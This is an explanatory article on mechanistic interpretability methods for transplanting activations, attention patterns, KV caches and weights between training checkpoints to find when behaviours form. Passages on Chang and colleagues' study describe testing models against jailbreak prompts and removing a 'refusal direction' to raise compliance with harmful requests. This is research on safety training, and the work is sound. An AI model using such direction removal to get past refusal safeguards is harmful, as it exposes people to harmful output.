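# Transplanting activations and weights between training checkpoints to find when and how behaviors form

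## What transplanting between checkpoints can show

Developers usually save copies of a neural network's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Each checkpoint is a complete model that anyone with the file can run and examine, and a few projects publish hundreds of them. Transplanting between checkpoints means copying some internal part of one checkpoint (the donor) into another (the recipient), then running the hybrid to see whether it takes on a behavior of the donor. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs.

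Suppose a language model can't name the city where a landmark stands at training step 2,000, but can at step 10,000. Between those steps, nearly every weight has changed. The model's attention has shifted from some words to others, its internal vectors have grown, and its loss (average prediction error) has fallen. A researcher could list every difference between the two checkpoints and still not know which one produces the new behavior. One way to find out is to transplant one changed part at a time from one checkpoint into the other, leaving the rest of the recipient unchanged.

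### The parts of a transformer

Most of the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current chatbots. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer *n* as a plain sum:

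stream after layer *n* = embedding + everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to *n* have added

This additive form is what makes transplants practical. A component's contribution is a separate term, and a researcher can exchange that term for another.

An attention block moves information between positions. It contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where a head attends. The query matrix turns the vector at the current position into a query, and the key matrix turns the vector at each available position into a key. In a language model that predicts the next token, the available positions are the current one and those before it. The dot product of a query and a key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, gives a score for that pair of positions. A softmax function converts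 the scores into positive weights that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. The value and output matrices determine what the head moves. The value matrix extracts information from the positions the head attends to, and the output matrix writes the weighted mixture back into the residual stream.

A feed-forward block, often called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, usually mapping it into a much larger space whose coordinates are the block's neurons. It then applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original size.

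Transformers also contain normalization steps, which in most current models rescale the vector before a block processes it. For a fixed input, this mostly means dividing the vector by a single number. The same added vector therefore has less effect when the rest of the stream is large, which complicates transplants when the donor and recipient streams differ in magnitude.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. To measure a specific behavior, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a specific wrong token.

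### Circuits and activation patching in one model

Few behaviors come from a single component. A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a behavior, and the connections between them.

The most studied circuit contains an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. After "A B ... A" it promotes B, whatever A and B are. It normally depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which copies information about each token into the next position, so that B's position also holds information about the A before it.

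Researchers use activation patching to find the components of a circuit. They replace an internal activation during a run of the model with one recorded elsewhere, and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two sentences, "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Rome", and "The Louvre is in", which should lead to "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre sentence and saves one activation, such as the output of the feed-forward block in layer 5. The researcher then runs the same model on the Colosseum sentence, overwrites that block's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, the block carries information about which landmark the sentence names. Repeating this for every layer shows where that information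 matters.

The second sentence determines which components the map can show. The two sentences above share their language and grammar, so components that deal only with those will show no effect. If the source were the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would locate where the model represents the language of the prompt.

The direction of the transplant also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying the other way tests whether the model needs the original activation to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can disagree. If component C works only when A and B both work, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still wrong, but damaging either one breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring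 either is enough, and damaging just one leaves the behavior intact.

### The same input, another checkpoint

A transplant between checkpoints changes one thing in this procedure. Both runs now receive the same sentence, "The Colosseum is in", and the saved activation comes from a different checkpoint. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws the contrast in these terms: ordinary patching uses one model and two inputs, while cross-model patching uses two models and one fixed input. Activation patching with an activation from another checkpoint is an activation graft, and its effect on the example is

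effect = logit difference of the recipient with the donor's activation − logit difference of the recipient alone

Suppose the step-10,000 checkpoint is the donor and the step-2,000 checkpoint is the recipient. A large positive effect means that the transplanted activation contains something useful for the behavior and that the recipient's later layers can already use it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) calls the part of such a hybrid before the cut the "writer" and the part after it the "reader". A transplant with no effect is harder to interpret, because the writer may have produced nothing relevant at that location, or the step-2,000 reader may be unable to use it.

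Suppose a model needs two attention heads working in parallel to name the city, and both formed after step 2,000. Copying the late output of just one head into the early model doesn't improve it, but copying the early output of either head into the late model breaks the behavior. A researcher who copies one head at a time, and only from late to early, would therefore miss both.

A transplanted activation also reflects everything the donor's earlier layers did with the sentence, so a successful graft of layer 8's output doesn't prove that layer 8's weights made the difference. It shows where the difference takes effect, which is the role that *Weight Patching* assigns to cross-model activation patching. To test what a component itself has learned, researchers can instead do a parameter transplant, in which they copy the component's weights and let the recipient compute its own activations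 with them.

The measured effect of a transplant also depends on the rest of the model. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) raise this problem for ordinary patching. If patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5, patching one place at a time generally cannot show whether that head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head changed. They tested this directly for one connection in a known circuit of the small language model GPT-2, and the effect changed by a median of only 2.6 percent of its typical size. That is reassuring about that connection, but both heads belonged to the same finished model. Between checkpoints thousands of training steps apart, nearly all of the rest of the model differs, so a head's contribution at step 10,000 is at best a guess at what it would contribute at step 2,000.

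The donor can also come from a different training run, such as fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. The models before and after fine-tuning share a training history, and transplants between them can help separate the parts that carry the new behavior from parts that the extra training changed without consequence.

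### Watching a measurement rise

A much easier way to study how behaviors form is to measure something at every checkpoint and plot it against the training step. In its teaching material, the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends tracking the loss on relevant text, attention patterns, probe accuracy and the effect of removing components. The group adds that a circuit that forms when a capability emerges is likely to be necessary for it. That timing is a reasonable hint about where to look, but it is weak evidence that the circuit is necessary.

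A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to recover information, such as the country a landmark is in, from a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. Rising probe accuracy therefore shows that the information has become available, but does not show that the model uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) calls for interventions for the same reason. Even a conspicuous structure can be unused or harmful. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of neurons that respond to one class of output. These neurons once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work, but later studies found that they harm performance and are left over from early training.

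Coincidence in time has a similar weakness. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form in the same short stretch of training in which models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which they call in-context learning. They noted that the models might have learned something more general at that point, how to combine layers through the residual stream, and that this might have produced both the induction heads and other mechanisms that help with in-context learning. They also had data from only 15 points in training for their large models, and with so few, two curves can easily seem to rise together.

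A component can also form long before the behavior appears. In grokking, the standard example, a network reaches a low error on its training examples early but does poorly on unseen examples until much later in training. Researchers study grokking mostly in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Barez and colleagues report that in these networks, the circuit that generalizes grows gradually during the long plateau, before accuracy on unseen examples rises. Someone looking for whatever else jumped when accuracy did could easily overlook this circuit.

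A researcher can use a transplant to separate things that increased together during training, by moving one of them into the earlier model without the others. However, no training run produced the resulting hybrid, and the transfer itself may disturb it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore compares its patches with a transfer between checkpoints on the same input to measure that disturbance.

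### Producing a behavior and causing it to form

People often call a component "responsible" for a behavior without separating the question of which component produces the behavior at step *t* from the question of what made training build that component. Biologists have long separated the corresponding questions about animals. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies to AI Niko Tinbergen's 1963 scheme, which treats the mechanism behind a behavior and the behavior's development over an individual's life as separate topics. Biderman and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have mostly asked why a model gave a certain output and too seldom why it developed the behavior, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field's priorities in much the same way.

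A transplant into a frozen model, whose weights are no longer updated, tests which component produces a behavior. For example, it can show that an attention head from a later checkpoint is enough to produce part of the behavior in an early one. It doesn't test how the training data and weight updates shaped that head.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Copying Before Suppression*. They moved mature attention heads into early checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models. The early models copy a name that the sentence repeats, wrongly favoring it, and a head that suppresses the name becomes active only later in training. Transplanting that head supports the claim that the early models lack suppression, but it doesn't show why copying came first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.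 Dahiya and Blondin write that telling these explanations apart would require changing the data or interfering with copying during training, and then measuring the effect on suppression.

Barez and colleagues explain that removing the head from the finished model shows that the model depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not that the head's formation caused the capability.

Showing how a behavior forms requires intervening during training. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that every attention head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it. An induction head then no longer needed a previous-token head in an earlier layer. With this change, single-layer models became good at in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models improved at it earlier than usual. This is much better evidence about formation than two curves changing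 at the same time, although Olsson and colleagues were cautious about applying it to large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

Changing a model during training has side effects because the change affects every later weight update. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a study of grokking, mixed the internal representations of different examples during training and observed a delay in grokking. But the mixing may also have altered the gradients and the running statistics kept by the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), either of which could have contributed to the delay. For this reason, the study calls its evidence "interventional" and avoids the word "causal". A transplant into a frozen model avoids this problem because the weights don't change after the swap.

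## Choosing the runs, the checkpoints and the measure of behavior

A transplant can only work if the recipient is able to use what it receives, so the first thing to choose is the pair of models. Two models with a long shared history are more likely to use the same attention head for the same job, and to represent the same information along the same direction in the residual stream. From most to least comparable, the usual pairs are:

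1. two checkpoints of one training run
2. two fine-tuned versions of one base model, or the base model and one of them
3. two runs that share only their initialization (the random starting weights) or only their data order
4. two runs with the same recipe but different random seeds, which usually change both

The order of the first two isn't strict. Fine-tuning tends to change the weights only a little, so two fine-tunes of a finished model can be more alike than the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 143,000 of one run.

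### A shared ancestor or a repeated seed

In October 2026, Chang, Kuo and colleagues tested whether two runs with the same seed can be treated as one run, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from DataDecide, a public collection with three 1-billion-parameter training runs for each of 25 data recipes. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. Then they sampled 20 responses from each of the 150 resulting models to each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into answering harmful requests, and correlated the models' per-prompt rates of non-refusal.

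On Chang and colleagues' main data recipe, two fine-tunes of the same base model correlated at 0.985, and fine-tunes of base models with different seeds at 0.814. They then retrained one of the base models twice from its original seed, with the same starting weights and data order, so that only the hardware, the software and small irregularities in GPU arithmetic could differ. Fine-tunes from different runs of this seed correlated at 0.844 on average. Repeating the seed therefore raised the correlation by less than a fifth as much as sharing a base model did.

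Sharing only the initialization or only the data order, rather than the whole seed, made even less difference. Pairs of runs that shared only the initialization correlated at 0.822, as did pairs that shared only the data order, and pairs that shared neither correlated at 0.823. On this evidence, the third and fourth ranks are tied, at least for finished models. A shared initialization presumably matters more near the start of training, since the runs are identical at step 0, but this experiment doesn't cover that period.

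These correlations measure behavior, but a transplant depends on the models' internal activations and weights. Chang and colleagues also compared the models' refusal directions, the difference between a model's average activation on harmful instructions and on harmless ones. The directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.947 between fine-tunes of one base model and −0.021 between runs with different seeds, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Removing the direction from another fine-tune of the same base raised a model's compliance with harmful requests about as much as removing its own direction did. A direction from another seed had almost no effect until they rotated it to correct for the mismatch between the two models' internal coordinates. An unadjusted transplant between seeds can therefore fail even when both models contain the mechanism.

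Other seeds are more useful for replication. A researcher can do the whole experiment within one run, then repeat it within each of the others. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine extra seeds for five sizes of Pythia and found that learning curves were similar across seeds, though individual answers differed more. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. Narrow measures also vary more than broad ones. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the overall score on one benchmark of social stereotypes varied by 3.9 percentage points across ten seeds, but its score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4.

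### Public checkpoints and their gaps

Pythia is still the standard choice for studying the first steps of training because its checkpoints start so early. Each training step processes about 2.1 million tokens, and each run has 154 checkpoints. The table compares it with other public models.

| Models | Saved steps | Too early or too fast to resolve |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (14M to 12B parameters) and PolyPythias (14M to 410M) | 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | Changes between steps 512 and 1,000, or within any later 1,000 steps |
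| OLMo 1B (2024) | From step 1,000 (2 billion tokens) | The first 2 billion tokens |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | From step 5,000 (20 billion tokens) | The formation of the first induction heads |
| OLMo 2 1B, main run | Only six before step 30,000 | Most early circuit formation |
| OLMo 2 1B, early-training rerun | Every 1,000 from 0 to 37,000 | The first 2 billion tokens, and everything after step 37,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Mostly every 1,000, with irregular extras from step 150 | Most changes within 1,000 steps |
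| Olmo 3 7B | 0, then multiples of 1,000 | The first 4 billion tokens |
| TinyLlama | From step 5,000 | Early circuit formation |
| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 | Nearly all early changes |

The gaps between checkpoints matter because much happens in them. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) report in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes. In Pythia, that is about steps 1,000 to 2,400, a period with only two checkpoints. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scored each head in Pythia 1B by how much more it attends to the correct token than to others, and counted it as an induction head if the ratio reached 50. No head qualified at step 512. The paper's main comparison skips from there to step 3,000, but a calibration run includes step 1,000, where the best head scored 125.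 The first induction head therefore formed between two neighboring public checkpoints. Studying how it formed requires resuming training from step 512 and saving more often.

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) have uneven checkpoint coverage early in training. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* fills the gap for the 1B model with a second run from the same step-0 weights, but Ai2 warns that this run isn't identical to the original. Given what Chang and colleagues found about reruns, it is safer to treat the two as related but separate runs and take both donor and recipient from the same one. Both repositories include checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, so a researcher can measure how far the runs have diverged at those steps.

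*Olmo 3* (2025) divides base training into pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a stage that extends the model to longer texts. Ai2 released intermediate checkpoints from these stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from all three. The step count restarts at each stage, so "step 2,000" is ambiguous unless the stage is also given. The pretraining checkpoints in that study skip from step 0 to step 1,000. One Olmo 3 step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so the first trained checkpoint comes after about 4.2 billion tokens, near the end of the period when induction heads usually form.

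Ai2 provides a model at the end of each post-training stage: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Comparing these models can help show which stage changed a behavior, but it can't show a change within the first few dozen updates. For those early updates, cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of fine-tuning for the 32B reasoning model, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. The older OLMo 2 7B Instruct model has checkpoints every 60 steps up to 360.

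Amber and Crystal, two 7B models from the LLM360 project, differ in their training data, with more code in Crystal's. *What do Language Models Learn and When? (2026)* samples them about every 20 billion tokens, which is often enough to track slow changes in ability but not the formation of attention heads early in training.

The files for any of these models are worth checking before use. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that 10 of 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model family, were byte-for-byte duplicates, and that there was no way to tell which step number was right. On the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the user Neelectric listed seven missing steps in OLMo 2 7B.

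The starting checkpoint that a model card names can be wrong too. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 2 1B weights named in the model card, and their result was at a distance of 4,955 from Ai2's own fine-tuned model, measured over all parameters. Two of their own fine-tunes were only 43 apart. Ai2 had started from another branch of the repository, and when Chang and colleagues did the same, the distance fell to 16. This comparison takes minutes and can prevent an entire experiment from being run on the wrong starting checkpoint.

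### Logit difference, accuracy and sudden jumps

For a prompt with one correct answer and one natural wrong one, the logit difference is usually the best measure. It records how strongly the model prefers the correct token over the wrong one, while accuracy records only which token is ahead. A transplant that moves the logit difference from −3 to −0.1 removes most of the model's preference for the wrong answer, but accuracy stays at zero. The sign also matters, because early in training a model can go through a period of reliably preferring the wrong answer.

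Some tasks have several correct answers. For example, any number above 32 correctly completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". In this case, Tigges and colleagues measured the difference in total probability between valid and invalid answers. They otherwise preferred logits, because probabilities can hide components that work against the correct answer. If the correct token's probability is already close to zero, such a component can hardly lower it further.

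Accuracy can also make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose that the logit differences on a set of prompts form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that their average rises by 0.5 at every checkpoint, from −2 to 2. Accuracy then goes

0, 0, 2, 16, 50, 84, 98, 100, 100 percent.

Two thirds of the rise takes place in two intervals, although the model improved by the same amount in every interval. The rise looks even more sudden when answers are long and every token has to be right. With ten independent tokens, raising the accuracy per token from 50 to 80 to 95 percent raises the share of perfect answers from 0.1 to 11 to 60 percent.

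Thresholds on components have the same effect. Xu counted the attention sinks in OLMo 1B, which are heads that send most of their attention to the first token regardless of the text. Their share of all heads rose from 7 to 70 percent between two sampled checkpoints, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. But each head had to pass a cutoff to count, and the checkpoints were 147 billion tokens apart. Xu acknowledges that more closely spaced checkpoints could show a smoother change.

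Still, some jumps appear even when the measure has no threshold. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words like "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well distances between the model's internal vectors predicted human judgments of similarity, and found that this rose markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000. It is sensible to plot a continuous measure next to the accuracy at every available checkpoint around the jump.

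The logit difference compares only two tokens, so a model can score "are" above "is" while giving both a low probability. The correct token's log-probability is therefore a useful second measure. The typical size of logits also changes during training, so a raw difference of 2 may not be comparable between two checkpoints.

A less obvious problem is that logits depend on the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores. The model has to learn this matrix too. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write a token's logit as the dot product of the final vector *h* and that token's row *w* of the matrix. Between two checkpoints it changes by

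change in logit = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term comes from a better internal vector, the second from a better unembedding, and the third from both changing together. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia 1B at step 1,000 wrongly prefers "is", but the same internal vector yields "are" when multiplied by the final checkpoint's unembedding.

He and colleagues found that Pythia's unembedding reorganizes between about steps 512 and 1,600, the same period in which many studies place the start of a behavior. They trained small models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up sooner with what a probe could read from the internal vectors, and the final loss hardly changed. An early recipient may therefore fail to express a useful graft because its unembedding hasn't reorganized yet. Scoring the hybrid with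 both the recipient's and the donor's unembeddings helps to distinguish this case from a graft that carries nothing useful.

### Separate prompts for selection and testing

Pythia-160M has 144 attention heads. Even if none of them affected a behavior, measurement noise would put the highest-scoring head about 2.6 standard errors above zero on average. Testing that head again on the same prompts would reproduce the same chance result. He et al. avoided this by splitting their prompts at random, choosing the eight most important features of the unembedding on one half, and measuring the effect of removing them on the other half.

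Randomly splitting the prompts into a selection set and a test set guards against results that are due to luck, but both sets still share any quirks in how the prompts were written. In Rivière and Trott's original sentences, the helpful word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that always attends to the previous word would have seemed to respond to meaning. They therefore inserted "kind of" between the two words, and in another test changed the helpful word's part of speech. The heads they had found in the 14M model did poorly on the changed sentences, while several in the 410M model still attended to the helpful word. The test prompts should differ from the selection prompts in any feature that could explain the result more simply, such as word position or particular names.

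### The same head or the same role

After choosing a component to study, the researcher must decide what counts as the same component at another checkpoint. For an attention head, it could be the head with the same layer and number, or whichever head performs the same function.

Tigges and colleagues showed how far the two can diverge. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Name-mover heads help by attending to the correct name and copying it.

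In Pythia-160M, task performance stayed level while individual attention heads changed roles. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, which promotes the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training, just as a head in another layer took it up.

To test whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues identified the relevant heads again at each checkpoint. For each of three steps in the name task, they divided the effect of disabling those heads by the effect of disabling everything that could feed into that step. The heads' share of the effect was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the heads that act directly on the output. These shares stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads dropped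 out. This is good evidence that the algorithm persists, but it covers one task in one model family, and Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could give different results.

Xu's results for induction are similar. In all three models, of the heads that were among the first to pass the test or that passed it at the end of training, only about a third did both. A researcher who picks heads from the final model and traces them backward would miss those that performed induction only earlier in training.

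Searching again by attention pattern can miss heads that still contribute to the behavior, though. One OLMoE head's induction score fell from 156 to 1, yet removing the head from the final model still lowered accuracy on the induction test by 3.1 percentage points, from a baseline of 4 to 5 percent. The head had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token, which is another step of the same mechanism. Three heads in Pythia that lost their induction pattern became attention sinks, and removing them made no difference.

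Which attention head to compare across checkpoints depends on the claim being tested. A study of how training changed one head's weights can follow the head with the same layer and number throughout. If the question is when a model acquired a mechanism, the researchers need to search each checkpoint for the heads that play the role, and confirm by intervention that those heads matter. When the role has moved to a different head, a failed transplant of the old one is weak evidence that the mechanism is absent.

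Kumon and Yanaka (2026) applied the second approach to grammar in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They patched between two sentences within the same checkpoint of Pythia 1B, at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. The sentences differ in whether a word such as "who" leaves a gap later. After "The man knows who the teacher liked" the sentence can end, but after "The man knows that the teacher liked" it needs an object such as "her". Their score measures how far patching shifts the model's odds between the two continuations.

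For embedded questions like this one, the scores in the residual stream were close to their final level by step 4,000. For pseudo-clefts ("Who the dancer is listening to is ..."), the scores were still below their final level at step 10,000. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common in a standard collection of English text, and Kumon and Yanaka attribute the delay to this difference. Their explanation is plausible, and they saw the same trend in other constructions. But the constructions also differ in structure, and nobody varied their frequency in the training data. The score also grows as a model becomes more confident, so part of the rise may reflect stronger preferences rather than a new mechanism. Kumon and Yanaka sampled no checkpoints between steps 10,000 and 143,000, so their results don't show when the rarer construction caught up.

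## Choosing what to move: activations, attention patterns, weights or whole layers

Once a researcher has a pair of checkpoints and a measure of the behavior, the next decision is what to copy. The options differ in how much the recipient still computes for itself, and this determines what a success or a failure means. The procedures below use this notation:

- D is the donor and R the recipient.
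- x is the input, usually a prompt.
- s is the site, the place in the model where the transplant happens, such as head 3 of layer 5.
- act(D, s, x) is the activation at s when D runs on x.
- W(D, s) is the set of weights that D has at s.

### Activation graft

```
v = act(D, s, x)
run R on x, but replace its activation at s with v
score the output
```

The recipient, R, computes everything except the activation at s, which comes from the donor. If the score rises, R's later layers can use that activation, regardless of which donor weights produced it. A null result is ambiguous because the activation may be irrelevant, in a form that R can't use, or ineffective without a second component.

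A wider graft site overwrites more of what the recipient computed. Grafting one head's output leaves the rest of the residual stream intact, while grafting the whole stream at one position erases everything the recipient had gathered there. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, object that activation patching can't show whether a component adds new information or passes along what earlier layers computed. Grafting the whole stream at every position after layer k erases everything from the recipient's first k layers, so the hybrid behaves exactly as if the researcher had copied the weights of the donor's embedding and first k layers.

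Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching large parts of the model first, then narrowing down. This also saves work when patching between checkpoints, because if transplanting the whole residual stream at a given depth has no effect, a single head there is a poor first candidate.

### Attention-pattern swap

```
P = attention pattern of head s when D runs on x
run R on x, but at head s use P instead of R's own pattern
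    (R's own values and output matrix stay in place)
score the output
```

Transplanting only a head's attention pattern changes where the head attends, but the recipient still extracts the values from its own residual stream and writes the result with its own output matrix. If the score rises, better-directed attention is enough to produce that much of the change. If it doesn't, the head may be attending to the right token but moving nothing useful from it. The researcher can check this by also copying the donor's values and output matrix.

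Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, tried a version in which the recipient keeps learning. They gave an untrained image classifier the attention patterns of a pretrained one and trained all its other weights. It reached 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with 83.0 for training from scratch and 85.7 for fine-tuning the whole pretrained model. Copying only the queries, which let the new model adjust its patterns through its keys, gave 85.6.

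Good attention patterns help a network learn the rest, but this doesn't show that a frozen early checkpoint could use them, since its value and output matrices can't adapt. Researchers who study how induction heads form also hold one part fixed while training continues, to answer the same kind of question about learning.

### Exchange of stored keys and values

When a language model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. One checkpoint can continue an answer from another checkpoint's cache.

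```
run D on positions 1 to p of x, saving every layer's keys and values
run R from position p + 1 onward, attending to D's saved keys and values
score the answer
```

The recipient computes its own queries, keys, values, feed-forward outputs and logits from position p + 1 onward. If it shows the behavior, the donor's processing of the tokens up to p was enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the relevant change may lie in how the donor processes later positions, or the recipient may be unable to use the donor's keys and values.

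*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on each of 12 tasks, then swapped KV caches between each fine-tuned model and its original. Habits such as always answering in German generally moved with the cache, but skills such as extracting records in a fixed format generally didn't.

The cutoff p can change the result. Adding just the last prompt token to the donor's share substantially changed the results for dispositions such as giving harmful advice. Much of the effect came from that token, the system prompt and the markers between chat turns. These tokens are the same in every training example, and Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning can "write" a behavior into such positions. A researcher who leaves these tokens out of the exchange could wrongly conclude that the cache plays no part.

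### Parameter transplant

```
H = a copy of R
W(H, s) = W(D, s)
run H on x and score the output
```

In a weight transplant, the recipient R computes every activation itself, including the inputs to the transplanted component. A rise in the score is therefore the most direct evidence that the component's own weights learned something relevant. It shows that those weights are enough to produce that much of the behavior when the rest of the model is R. If the score doesn't rise, the weights may still be relevant but need an input that R's earlier layers don't produce yet.

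The researcher also has to decide which weights belong to a component. Dahiya and Blondin copied all four matrices of an attention head. In many newer models, several heads share key and value matrices, so copying these for one head would alter the others. *Weight Patching* therefore copies only a head's query and output matrices, so a transplant may fail simply because the donor's keys or values are missing. For a neuron, it copies all the incoming and outgoing weights.

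Activation grafts and parameter transplants can identify different components. *Weight Patching* compared them on a Llama model before and after instruction tuning, using prompts that ask for an answer in capital letters. The activation grafts mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while the parameter transplants mainly identified neurons in early layers. Transplanting the selected early neurons restored much more of the behavior than transplanting the selected heads. *Weight Patching* sensibly concludes that the neurons create a signal that the heads gather and pass on.

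Testing every neuron in a 13-billion-parameter model took about 20 days on three graphics cards. *Weight Patching* approximates the results by multiplying each weight's change by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, then adding up the products. The approximation took 28 seconds, but only about half of its top 1,000 neurons matched those from the exact method. It is good enough for choosing candidates, which then need to be tested with real transplants.

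A parameter transplant can also apply to some token positions and not others. Nief and colleagues call this dynamic weight grafting:

```
for each position t in x:
    if t is a chosen position, process it with D's weights at s
    otherwise, process it with R's weights
```

One study fine-tuned four language models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer, with the original weights at all other tokens, recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. This method can distinguish looking up a fact when the name appears from retrieving it just before answering. Activation patching has difficulty making this distinction because an activation at the last token may already contain what the model looked up at the name.

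Any parameter transplant relies on the same matrix having a compatible function in both models. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) tested a related property by averaging the weights of two image classifiers in varying proportions. Accuracy stayed high at every proportion when both classifiers were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It dropped when they were trained from random weights, even if both started from the same random weights. Although a hybrid made by transplanting parameters isn't an average, this result is another reason to prefer pairs of models with a long shared training history for parameter transplants.

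### Stitching

```
h = residual stream after layer k when D runs on x, at every position
h = T(h), where T is a simple trained map
run R's layers from k + 1 onward on h
score the output
```

T translates between the two models' coordinates. Without it, stitching is the same as grafting the whole residual stream. T is usually linear, and researchers train it on the task while keeping D and R frozen. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) measures the result as a stitching penalty, the loss of the stitched model minus the loss of R. A negative penalty means the donor's lower layers work better with R's upper layers than R's own lower layers do.

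A low penalty shows only that R's upper layers can use the donor's representation after a simple translation. If T was trained successfully, a high penalty is evidence that no such translation would make the representation usable by those layers. A high penalty is therefore more informative than a failed graft between separate runs without T, which can fail because of mismatched coordinates alone.

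T could also learn part of the task itself. Bansal and colleagues checked for this by stitching an untrained network's lower layers into a trained network. The penalty was high, especially at deeper layers, so their T couldn't make up for missing features. Any study that trains a T needs this check.

### Measuring the gap closed

A change of 2 in the logit difference may be most of the distance between two checkpoints or very little of it. Researchers therefore often report the gap closed:

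gap closed = (hybrid − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is the average score of that model. Suppose the early recipient has a logit difference of −1 on the landmark prompts and the late donor has 3, so the gap is 4. Three invented transplants give these results:

| Transplant | Hybrid's logit difference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block | 1 | 50% |
| Head A | 4 | 125% |
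| Head B | −2 | −25% |

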